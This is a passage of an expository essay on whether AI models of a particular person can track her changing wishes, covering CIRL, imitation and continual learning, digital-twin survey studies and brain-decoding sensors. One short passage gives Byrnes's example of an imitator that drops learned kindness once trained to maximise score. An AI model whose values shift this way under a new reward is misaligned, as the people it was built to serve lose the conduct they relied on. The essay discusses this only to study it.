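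An assistant has to keep asking questions at a steady rate to keep its model of a person up to date. If it asks Ana about the trip every second day and she always answers truthfully, the probability that her latest answer is still right never falls below 0.90. If it asks once a week, the probability averages 0.78 and falls to 0.63 on the last day before the next question. If it asks every 30 days, the average is 0.58, hardly better than guessing. More experience with Ana doesn't reduce the number of questions needed, because each answer goes out of date as quickly as the one before.

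She would presumably get tired of this. It makes more sense to ask just before an expensive or irreversible action, when one answer is more useful than several earlier in the week. Grouping questions together may also make them less of a nuisance. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoque and colleagues (2021), who thought that people often find it easier to help several times in a row than to be interrupted at scattered moments. The imitator in that experiment starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts less often. Like the theory, though, this method relies on the imitator's estimate of its own error, and an imitator without the storm alerts can't distinguish stormy days from calm ones.

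### Learning the goal instead of the actions

An AI can also keep learning from Ana without copying her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposed a game, usually called CIRL, in which a robot tries to work out what a person wants while helping her get it. The person and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. For Ana, θ might represent how much she cares about price compared with legroom.

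The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities when Ana acts:

P(θ | her action) ∝ P(θ) × P(her action | situation, θ)

The robot then chooses its own action using those probabilities. Since its reward is Ana's reward, it benefits from learning more about θ and may act to find out. Ana also benefits if it learns, so she may act to teach it. For example, she could be choosing between a cheap seat with good legroom, which is best for her whatever the weights, and an expensive seat with slightly more legroom. If she were booking alone, she would take the cheap seat, and the robot would learn nothing. In the game, she could benefit from taking the expensive seat once, so that the robot books the right seats for years.

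According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who acts as she would in isolation generally does worse in this game than one who takes the robot's learning into account. They also showed that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state of the world. This problem grows quickly because the planner has to choose what Ana would do under every possible θ. With four actions and ten values of θ, there are 4^10, or about a million, combinations to consider for a single step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using Ana's full knowledge of the game, including θ. Their method also drops the assumption that she is perfectly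 rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the simulated person taught the robot, and the robot did better for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

CIRL doesn't by itself keep the robot's model up to date, because θ is fixed in the original formulation. Suppose θ records whether Ana wants the trip, and she sends one message a day whose tone is right about this 80% of the time. The robot becomes less responsive to a change of mind the longer it has observed her. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that she wants to go by 4, so ten of them take the odds from even to about a million to one. If she then changes her mind, it takes ten "no" messages to bring the robot back to even odds. After a hundred "yes" messages, it would take a hundred "no" messages. The filter for the two-state example, which allows for a change every night, needs only two contrary signals to switch.

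The game assumes that θ is the only thing hidden from the robot. Reading θ as Ana's lasting aims, and putting her passing wishes in the description of the situation, would therefore require the robot to observe her moods and plans, which are hidden too. Letting θ change over time would bring back the predict step of a filter, but also raise the question of whether the AI may influence the change.

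Wyeth expects that a successful version of CIRL would still end up containing an emulation of Ana, even though the robot has no use for some facts about her, such as how she bends her wrist when flossing. He gives the same reason as for any AI that works for her across a huge range of tasks, but he does not prove the claim. If he is right, this version of CIRL would have the problem of drift too.

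### A person who is still finding out what she wants

CIRL also assumes that Ana knows θ, but often she won't. If she has just moved to a new city, she has to try several cafés to find out which she likes, and an assistant watching her may mistake a café she is only trying for one she prefers.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this situation with a person playing a set of slot machines. She doesn't know how well each machine pays and learns by playing. The robot sees which machines she plays but not what she wins. Chan and colleagues worked out conditions under which the robot can help her, and found that people who do better alone don't necessarily do better with help. A person's way of playing can be more useful to the robot if it reveals what she has won, and small experiments supported this.

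Two ways of choosing a café illustrate how this can happen. Suppose Ana enjoys 75% of lunches at café A and 25% of lunches at café B, but doesn't know this at first.

She could try each café three times and then stay with the one where she had more good lunches, tossing a coin if they tie. She would settle on A with probability 0.90 and enjoy 70% of her lunches in the long run. Alternatively, she could return to the same café after a good lunch and switch after a bad one. She would then eat three quarters of her lunches at A and enjoy 62.5% of all her lunches.

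An assistant that knows her method could watch for a long time and then take over the choice. If she settles on one café, the assistant learns which one, but it can't see how the trial lunches went. It will be wrong as often as she is, so she still enjoys 70% of her lunches. If she switches after every bad lunch, she does worse on her own than if she had settled, but each choice shows the assistant whether she enjoyed the last meal. The assistant can eventually identify A as the better café almost with certainty, and she then enjoys 75% of her lunches.

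All this depends on the assistant knowing how Ana learns. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) addresses the same problem of inferring preferences from someone who is still learning. Suppose Ana has settled on café A, and the assistant wrongly assumes that she has always known her tastes and goes to her favourite 80% of the time. Each further lunch at A multiplies the assistant's odds in favour of A by 4, so after ten lunches it is a million to one sure. But Ana stopped learning after the trial lunches, so the later ones add no information and the correct odds are still about 9 to 1. An assistant that is so sure of A won't suggest giving B another chance, though in about one case in ten that would be the best advice it could give her.

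### Imitating someone who learns for years

Over months and years, Ana may learn a new profession, with concepts she didn't have before, and come to want things she couldn't have described earlier. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that imitation can reproduce this process. He and Wyeth argued about it at length in the comments on an earlier version of Wyeth's plan.

Byrnes accepted that imitation learning could capture a snapshot of a person very well, but he thought it would miss how she figures things out over weeks and months. His reason was that her brain changes as she learns, whereas a trained model normally runs with fixed weights (the numbers adjusted during training). Wyeth answered that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too.

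Byrnes made the disagreement concrete by proposing a test with AlphaZero, a program that becomes good at chess by playing against itself. Suppose researchers stop its training at an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, train an ordinary network on records of its whole improvement up to that point, and then freeze the network. Byrnes was sure that the frozen network couldn't continue the improvement by itself and reach 3500. Wyeth at first agreed that it certainly couldn't. When Byrnes made clear that he also meant future imitation systems, Wyeth changed his answer and said it would work, provided the imitator could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero.

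Byrnes developed his argument in a later post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026). He gives the example of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that watches another program learn an Atari game over a million rounds of updates. After training, the transformer's weights are frozen, so to continue as the other program would, it has to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to that program's weights using only its temporary activations. He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find the other program's learning algorithm and run it. With real computers, he thinks the only practical way to know the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, which means running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

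One commenter on the post objected that a language model can write notes to itself, so that insights from earlier steps feed into later ones. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model that has never seen any linear algebra is given textbooks on it as input. The model reads the books and its own notes with the same fixed weights each time it produces a word, and he predicts that they would stay unintelligible to it, while a human student would slowly come to understand them. He says nobody has done this experiment. The commenter still found it plausible that training could teach a model to write notes it can use. Another commenter accepted much of the conclusion but attributed the limit to the transformer architecture, since a network with D layers can carry out at most about D steps of this kind of learning in one pass. On this view, a different architecture might succeed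 with the same imitation training.

Wyeth's answer is similar. He wants the imitation objective to select a system that itself keeps learning in the way the person does, by changing its weights if necessary, rather than to train a model by imitation and then add another learning objective. Byrnes found this easier to understand after restating it as a search through a family of learning algorithms for the one that matches a given person. He set aside whether the assumptions behind it were plausible. Wyeth concedes that a good continual learning algorithm would have to exist first, but sees no principled reason why imitation couldn't start from it. He also leans weakly towards thinking that small changes to current methods, such as occasional retraining, will be enough.

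The choice of objective also affects safety. If a system starts as an imitation of Ana and then improves by pursuing some other reward, the argument that imitation is probably safe no longer applies. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man program trained to imitate people who were all kind to the ghosts. If developers then train it to maximise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

There is little experimental evidence on the main question. One commenter cited a paper in which a network trained on records of another program's learning seemed to learn faster than that program. Byrnes pointed out that the network could have copied good strategies from later in the records, and the commenter conceded that the graph didn't rule this out. Byrnes suggested a cleaner experiment: cut off the records well before the original program has finished improving, and see whether the network goes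 on to beat everything it has seen. A positive result would be strong evidence against his view, at least for simple games.

The answer matters much less for an assistant that helps Ana day by day. If developers retrain it every month on what she has recently done, it only has to catch up with the result of her learning, without reproducing how she learned. Byrnes himself thinks language models are good at imitating a person who has studied an introductory subject for a month. Developers can also use the imitation objective throughout the retraining, so his Pac-Man example doesn't apply.

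But retraining can't do this for the fast emulation that Wyeth hopes for. An emulation that thinks 100 times as fast as Ana lives through a year in under four days, while Ana supplies less than four days of new evidence. The emulation has to learn for itself the rest of what she would have learned in a year. Wyeth accepts that imitating a person faithfully for 1,000 years may be hard, and adds that it isn't clear what the right answer would be, since no human has lived that long.

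## How well do today's language models track particular people over time?

Retraining an assistant on Ana's records helps only if the assistant can learn something about Ana in particular from them. Researchers have begun to measure this with language models, usually by putting a person's survey answers or an interview transcript into the prompt and asking the model to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a member of a group that does this with a very long prompt, a method the group calls "sideloading", reported surprisingly good results. Wyeth warned in the same comments that a prompted model is unlikely to generalise properly.

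### Comparing the model with the person's second answer

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life and views, then filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and used it to predict that person's answers.

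The first version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported a score of 85% on the General Social Survey, a questionnaire about Americans' opinions and circumstances. This figure is a ratio:

normalised accuracy = share of first answers that the model matches ÷ share of first answers that the person repeats two weeks later

According to the Stanford HAI article *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, participants did the tasks twice because people's preferences often change. If a person changes one answer in five after two weeks, a model that gets one in five of her first answers wrong matches them as well as she does.

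The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The model matched 69.4% of participants' answers when given only their interviews, and 72.8% when also given their answers to other survey questions. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so the ratio for the higher score is now 0.92. But always choosing the most common answer in the sample, which requires no knowledge of the person, matches 59.3%, a ratio of 0.75. The model's higher score is two thirds of the way from that baseline to the participants' own consistency. Demographic facts alone, such as age, race and party, gave 60.4%, so nearly all of the improvement over the baseline came from what people had said about themselves.

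The denominator measures how much people's answers change, but answers can change because people answer carelessly or because they change their minds. Suppose Ana's opinion on a yes-or-no question never changes, but she sometimes answers carelessly, so each answer reflects her opinion with probability 0.9. Two of her answers then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, however far apart they are. Now suppose instead that she always answers accurately but changes her mind with probability 0.016 a day. Answers two weeks apart again agree with probability 0.82, but answers twelve weeks apart agree with probability 0.53.

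If Ana is only careless, a model of her can stay accurate for years. It can score above 1, because a model that knows her settled opinion matches 90% of her answers, while her own answers match from one round to the next only 82% of the time. If she changes her mind, the same model is close to useless after three months. Two rounds of questions aren't enough to distinguish these cases, but a third round after a longer interval could be.

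Park and colleagues name measurement error, uncertainty and real drift as reasons why answers vary, and they correct for some of this variation. On questions with ordered answers, such as "agree" to "disagree", the correlation between the model's answers and the participants' was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. Correcting for inconsistency on both sides raised it to 0.74. This correction favours the model because it treats any real change within the two weeks as noise, yet the result is still clearly below 1. The 0.92 figure therefore makes the model look closer to the person than it is.

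The main score is also weak evidence of how quickly a model goes out of date, because the interview came just before the surveys and the model's information was about as fresh as the answers it had to predict. The methods ranked in the same order when scored against the answers from two weeks later.

An assistant that spends Ana's money would need to predict choices with real stakes, and the interviews didn't help the model do that. In economic games, such as deciding how much to give to a stranger, the model's average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of themselves may not reveal how they behave under different incentives.

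### Larger studies of digital twins

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions in four waves in early 2025. Language models acting as each person's "twin" received that person's answers about personality, abilities and economic preferences, then predicted that person's answers in 16 classic experiments on judgement and in a shopping task. The main version, built on GPT-4.1-mini, was 71.7% accurate, which is 0.88 of the 81.7% accuracy people reached when they retook the same tasks.

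However, random guessing reached 59.2%, a ratio of 0.72 to the human retest. Most of the 17 tasks give partial credit, because accuracy on any question with more than two possible answers is 1 minus the distance between the two answers being compared, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person says 5 scores 0.83, and always predicting 4 scores at least 0.5. The twins closed 56% of the gap between random guessing and the human retest.

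The interval between a person's first and second answers also varied. It was about four weeks for questions from the first wave and about two for questions from the third. Because the waves contained different questions, a difference in consistency could come from the questions rather than the interval, so comparing the waves can't reliably separate careless answers from changes of mind.

The same research group then ran a much harder test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Each twin, now built on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions as the person it modeled.

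| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows isn't statistically significant, but the correlation did improve. Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while the twins might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is wrong by one point, but the twins put the two people in the right order. Knowing the order can help a market researcher decide which of two customers is more likely to buy something, but it is much less useful to Ana, whose assistant has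 to get her own answer right.

On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those of the same model with no personal data (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so an assistant built this way would probably serve some users worse than others.

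These results look much worse than Park and colleagues' results, partly because the questions differ. Someone who has described her life for two hours has revealed a lot about her religion, family and politics, which the General Social Survey asks about. Park and colleagues found that their model could locate some answers in the transcript and infer others. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. There are fewer such clues to how people will respond in new experiments. Peng and colleagues also point out that the Park study calculated correlations across the questions that one person answered, while their own study calculated them across people for each question. A model that predicted the typical answer to each question, such as preferring holidays to tax returns, would do well on the first measure for almost anyone.

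Wyeth's warning about generalisation has some support here. The twins showed a strong tendency to stay with a preselected option (the default effect) in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the classic result from its training text. Wyeth also warned against fine-tuning, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data did no better overall than the prompted one. Fine-tuning did help in Park and colleagues' study, where a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, went from 69.0% to 75.2% on the General Social Survey after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. This is good evidence that fine-tuning helps with familiar questions, but it doesn't show how the model would do on unfamiliar ones.

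Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1 overall. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with several open models, including recent ones, and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 experimental effects found in people, while the other models with reported counts reproduced between 5 and 7. Yet three of these predicted individuals' answers more accurately than DeepSeek V4-Flash did, so reproducing average human behavior better evidently doesn't guarantee predicting particular people better.

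### Predicting later answers from older records

All of this concerns how well a model represents a person at roughly one time. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, come closer to testing whether a model stays up to date. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel of Dutch households called LISS. They built twins of panel members from answers given before 2023 and tested them on the same people's answers from 2023 and 2024. Each of their two tasks covered 500 people, chosen partly because they had answered many questions.

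In the task with the longer histories, the models had to predict people's answers to the panel's regular questions about topics such as health, work and politics. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly with no personal data, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of past answers plus the most relevant answers in full. Gemini 3 Flash did best, matching 51.5% with background facts and 53.6% with the fullest record. Years of answers therefore improved accuracy by only about two percentage points over background facts such as age, income and household.

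Old information is only one possible reason for the small gain. The twins had a person's answers to one-off surveys on other topics, but not her earlier answers to the regular questions, so they had to infer her views as well as keep them current. Jia and colleagues compare the twins with each other and with a model that has no personal data. It would also be useful to compare them with a baseline that copies each person's previous answer to the same question. If the baseline did much better, the twins' main difficulty would be inferring people's views. Its errors would show where people had changed.

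The twins matched people's answers best on family, politics and religion, and less well on leisure, personality and social integration. They were least accurate for people whose answers followed a rare pattern. This could be a problem for tracking, because a change of circumstances can make someone answer differently from both her former self and others with her background. A model that leans towards common patterns will tend to miss the change in her answers.

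Zhang and Ma tested whether it helps to tell the model what has changed around the person. They used COVID-Dynamic, a survey of the same people, repeated 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. They built twins of the participants and varied what the prompt said about the date, the state of the pandemic and recent events. For three of the four models, these variations changed accuracy in the tenth wave by at most half a percentage point. Gemma-4-31B-it stayed between 78.4% and 78.8%. The fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, did worse when the prompt gave a past date or described made-up events. Results across all the waves were similar.

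The models usually recognised the dates and events they were given, so they hadn't simply overlooked them. Zhang and Ma conclude that the twins have limited sensitivity to time. But the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much the participants' own answers changed. If someone's judgements were the same in May and October, knowing the date can't improve a prediction of them. The models may also have known about the events of 2020 from their training. The result is still discouraging for a developer who hopes to keep an assistant current by adding the news to its prompt. The information an assistant lacks about Ana is usually much more personal than the news.

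### Records in which the person changes

Another kind of test uses conversation histories in which the user's preferences change. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark with 20 invented users and over 180 histories of their conversations with a chatbot. Events in a user's life change what she likes, and at various points she asks for suggestions. The benchmark uses about 6,000 of these requests to test whether a model remembers her profile, keeps up with its changes and adapts its answers. A model that remembers everything she said about restaurants can still fail if it recommends a kind she no longer likes.

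Its successor, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), has over 1,000 invented users and more than 300 kinds of situation. The users mostly reveal their preferences indirectly, while asking for help with something else. This is more realistic, since Ana is more likely to ask for a quiet hotel near the station than to announce that she has become a light sleeper. *StreamProfileBench* (2026) objects that both versions rely on synthetic people, and instead tests whether models can build profiles from a stream of real users' data. This matters for measuring change because whoever invents a user decides when that user's tastes change and so knows the correct answer, whereas a real user may change gradually or for a reason she never writes down.

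DynToM applies the same idea to mental states. "Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others believe, feel and intend, and most tests of it cover a single moment. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (2025) describes 1,100 short stories, each with two characters, five connected scenes and 71 questions. Some questions are about a character's state in one scene, and others are about how it changed, such as how a character's belief differs between the second and fourth scenes.

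The first results, now old, came from ten models of the GPT-4o generation. They scored on average 44.7% below people, according to a review, *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), and did markedly worse when they had to follow a shift. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 96.48% for a purpose-built system called MMEA, well above the best general-purpose model it was compared with. MMEA keeps an explicit record of each character's view of events, mental state and history, and carries it from scene to scene, as a filter carries its estimate forward.

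The score comes from MMEA's own developers and covers 1,420 questions, which is the number that 20 stories supply and less than 2% of the benchmark. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that current systems can't follow a change in a written story. A model may still fail to use what it has worked out. For example, an assistant that can tell us Ana is exhausted may still book her on the six o'clock flight. The review describes another test, SimpleToM, in which Mary picks up a can of crisps that are mouldy inside. One question is whether she knows about the mould, and another is whether she will pay or complain. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) is about this difference between stating a mental state and reasoning from it, and counts DynToM's questions about shifts among the harder, applied kind.

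A written test has to contain enough information for its questions to have correct answers. If a character's mood changes because of a phone call, the story must mention the call or leave clues to it. Ana's storm alerts never reach the model, so they would make a bad question because no reader could answer it. A model could therefore score highly on DynToM and still lose track of her completely. To test for that, researchers would have to change something in a real person's surroundings without telling the model, then check whether it detects the change from the person's behaviour or at least becomes less certain. None of the studies above does this. Nearly all of them also compare answers to questions, whereas an assistant has to predict what someone does.

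Even a study that followed Ana for months could hide the problem in its average. Suppose 80% of people give the same answer as three months ago. A model that always repeats the old answer scores 80% and never notices a change. Another model gets half of the changed answers right, but wrongly predicts a change for 10% of the people who stayed the same. It scores

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The two scores are only two points apart, although one model detects half of the changes and the other detects none. Reporting accuracy separately for people who changed and people who didn't would make the difference obvious. But it would require a way to tell real changes from careless answers, which again means asking the same people more than twice.

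## Would sensors on the body or in the brain close the gap?

Questionnaires taken weeks or months apart miss nearly everything that happens to a person in between, and sensors could record some of it. The commenter who doubted that an imitation model can stay in sync with a person made an exception for someone who wears sensors at all times, because her surroundings would then affect the model as well as her. How much this helps depends on what the sensors record.

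Environment sensors, such as cameras, microphones and screen logs, record what reaches Ana. State sensors record something about Ana herself, such as her pulse, sleep or brain activity.

A screen log would solve the problem of the storm alerts. Without data on the alerts, the model agrees with Ana on 58% of days, and with the log it could agree with her on all of them. The log would also be easy to get, since an assistant that runs on her phone may already have access to her notifications.

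Environment sensors can help even if they miss much of what changes a person's mind. In the example of Ana's trip, she changes her mind with probability 0.1 a day, and a model that was right about her wish a week ago is right about it today with probability 0.60. Suppose the sensors record what caused half of her changes of mind, and the model correctly predicts the effect of each recorded cause. Then only the other half of the changes are unpredictable, and the probability after a week rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^7, or 0.74. If the sensors record nine causes in ten, it rises to 0.93.

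But it is a strong assumption that the model represents these effects correctly. A microphone can record bad news from Ana's sister, but the model still has to infer how the news affects her. A camera on Ana's glasses also records posters she never notices. Some changes have no outside cause that day, such as when she suddenly remembers a rough crossing from years ago.

State sensors could detect such a change without knowing its cause, but each reading describes only the moment at which someone took it. If a reading of Ana's wish is 90% accurate, its accuracy after t days is

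0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8^t

The sensor's reading is still right with probability 0.82 after one day, 0.70 after three and 0.58 after a week. For a perfect reading, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.76 and 0.60, so after a week a perfect sensor has almost no advantage. A reading from this morning that is 80% accurate is about as useful as a perfect one from two days ago.

Wyeth's condition was that nothing outside the model's features should help predict what Ana does. To meet it exactly, the model would need a complete reading of her state at some moment and a complete record of everything that has reached her since.

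### Biometric feature conditioning

Wyeth wants brain and body data mainly to help a network learn to imitate Ana in the first place. His proposal, biometric feature conditioning, responds to Yudkowsky's worry that a predictor has to be smarter than the person it predicts. Wyeth points out that predicting a deterministic agent's action is no harder than simulating the agent. If the network's inputs included detailed brain data, they would nearly determine Ana's next action. He hopes that training would then not favour something smarter than Ana over a simulation of her.

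The procedure in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* has roughly these steps:

1. Record Ana's situation, her brain and body data, and the action she takes.
2. Train a new network to predict the action from the situation and the recordings.
3. As training goes on, give the network increasingly outdated brain data.

The last step is meant to prevent a shortcut. Suppose Ana decides to cancel her ferry and taps the button a second later. A recording from that second contains her decision, so the network can detect the choice without learning why she made it. The refund notices in her mailbox offered the same kind of shortcut. But when the model acts for Ana, she may not have considered the question, so there may be no decision to detect. A recording from an hour earlier might show only that she was tired and worried. To use it, the network has to learn how she reacts to a storm alert in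 that state.

It isn't obvious how old the data should be. Ana may tap a button one second after deciding to, but she may decide on Monday to resign on Friday. Day-old data would hide the first decision and reveal the second. Older data hide more decisions but contain less information about her current state. Wyeth doesn't give a schedule. He hopes progress in the theory of generalisation will provide a firmer basis for the method, and he is optimistic that it doesn't need to be fully rigorous.

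Researchers who decode speech from brain recordings have already run into a different shortcut. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) examined an influential method for identifying the words a person is hearing. The method cuts the recording into three-second windows, one from the start of each word, and feeds all the windows of a sentence to a network together. Because the windows overlap, the network can work out how long each word lasted, which helps it identify the word. The method identified 22.3% of words from a list of 50 with real recordings, and 22.0% with artificial signals that contained no brain activity. Without the timing information, accuracy was 9.5% for real recordings and 5.8% for artificial signals.

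Several later studies had built on the method before Jayalath and Parker Jones noticed this. Developers of an imitation of Ana could run the same check by replacing her brain data with noise. The check would show whether the network doesn't use her brain data, but not whether it detects decisions she has already made.

### What brain recordings reveal today

The newest results without surgery come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. For *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) recorded one man 12,000 times while he imagined saying a digit. A simple network identified the digit 22.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The recordings took three visits to a magnetically shielded room.

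The digit was on a screen while the man imagined saying it, so the network may have partly detected what he saw. In their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of inner speech have to separate the brain's response to the cue from the thought. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that gives reason for concern. One person read or silently repeated five words. Decoders identified 30–40% of the words during reading, compared with 20% for guessing, and relied mostly on signals from the visual part of the brain. They did essentially no better than guessing on inner speech.

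Decoders do better with words that a person hears. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the true sentence. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) gives 88% as the best earlier result for whole sentences and attributes the difficulty to noisy signals. After removing the timing shortcut, Jayalath and Parker Jones reached 65.6% on sentences built from a 92-word vocabulary, and 36.6% when they combined five brain responses to each word. They used a public dataset in which one person listened to about 80 hours of speech, and they gave the decoder the start time of each word. This work would help an AI keep up with Ana only as a step towards decoding her thoughts, because a microphone can record what she hears far more accurately.

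Typing is easier to decode. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), Zhang, Levy and colleagues used MEG to record nine people for ten hours each while they typed sentences. Their system, Brain2Qwerty v2, had an average word error rate of 39%, and each doubling of the data improved accuracy by about the same amount. The signals came mainly from the brain area that controls finger movements, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. The system needs a room-sized scanner, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026).

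Part of the system's accuracy comes from a language model that turns noisy signals into fluent sentences. Without it, the error rate is 55%. But The Decoder reports that when the signals are weak, the language model can produce a fluent sentence that is completely wrong. One person typed that cars weren't allowed on a road, and the output was about a woman falling down the stairs. An assistant would probably handle gibberish better, because it could detect the error, whereas it could mistake a fluent sentence about cancelling a trip for a real request.

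Implants are far more accurate. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man paralysed by ALS who has 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. He used the interface at home for more than 3,800 hours to talk to his family and do a full-time job. When he tried to say sentences shown on a screen, the interface got over 99% of the words right. In everyday use, he rated 53.3% of sentences completely correct without changes and corrected another 12.9% himself. Most of the rest were mostly correct.

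This man was trying to speak, but Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, asked people with similar implants to only imagine speaking. They trained decoders on up to an hour of imagined speech, together with earlier recordings of attempted speech. The word error rate was 14–33% with a vocabulary of 50 words and 26–54% with a vocabulary of 125,000. Results can differ even more between individuals. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, a decoder had to identify which of eight words a participant was imagining. It was right 79% of the time for one person and 23% for another, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

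Kunz and colleagues also looked for thoughts that they hadn't asked participants to put into words. As two participants counted shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise, so the decoder had picked up some of their silent counting. When participants thought about something like a favourite film quote, the decoded sentences were "largely gibberish".

Decoders therefore work best when a person is trying to express something. This can greatly help someone who can't speak, but Ana can already speak and type, so an accurate decoder of attempted speech would mostly give her another way to tell the assistant what she wants. Decoders still handle unspoken changes of mind badly, and those are what an assistant would most need to detect.

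### When the signals themselves change

A decoder can also go out of date even if the person's wishes stay the same. The brain activity that accompanies a given word shifts from day to day, electrodes wear out, and people change how they use the system. The man in Card and colleagues' study switched from trying to speak aloud to silently moving his face, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute, but in copying tasks the system's accuracy was 96.5% for silent words, compared with over 99% for words he tried to say aloud.

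*Decoding the decoder* (Olak, Boccato and Ferrante, 2026) measured how quickly a speech decoder deteriorates, using 24 days of recordings from one person with an implant. The researchers gave the decoder a separate adjustment for each day. When they trained it on only the first 21 days and tested it on the last three with the adjustment from day 21, errors rose by about 6 percentage points, and by 10 to 13 points as the time gap grew. When they included the last three days in training, using the adjustment from day 21 added at most about 2 points. The rise in errors therefore came mostly from the lack of training examples from the new days.

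Kwon and colleagues' results don't show how well their decoder would perform under these conditions, because their test recordings came from the same session as some of the training data. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recommends reporting separately how much the signals change, how a fixed decoder performs, and how it performs after updates. Separate reporting would make it harder to mistake a frequently updated decoder for a stable one.

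Frequent recalibration can work very well for communication. Card and colleagues' system recalibrated its speech decoder in the background, and the man spent at most a few minutes each day calibrating the cursor decoder. He also saw each decoded sentence and could correct it. A sensor that monitored Ana's unspoken wishes would have no such check. If her signals changed, the assistant couldn't tell from the signals alone whether she had changed her mind or her brain now represented the same wish differently.

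Suppose Ana said yesterday that she wants to take the trip, so the assistant starts today with a 0.90 probability that she still does. The sensor then reads "no". If its readings are 90% accurate, the probability should drop to 0.50. If drift has reduced their accuracy to 75%, it should drop only to 0.75. An assistant that doesn't account for the drift would give the reading too much weight. To recalibrate the sensor, the assistant would have to ask Ana, which the sensor was supposed to make unnecessary.

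### Phones and wristbands

Phones and fitness trackers need no surgery or scanner, and people already carry them all day. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, collected data from the phones and fitness trackers of 497 students at a US university for ten weeks a year between 2018 and 2021. An app recorded location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep. The students also filled in short weekly surveys about their mental health.

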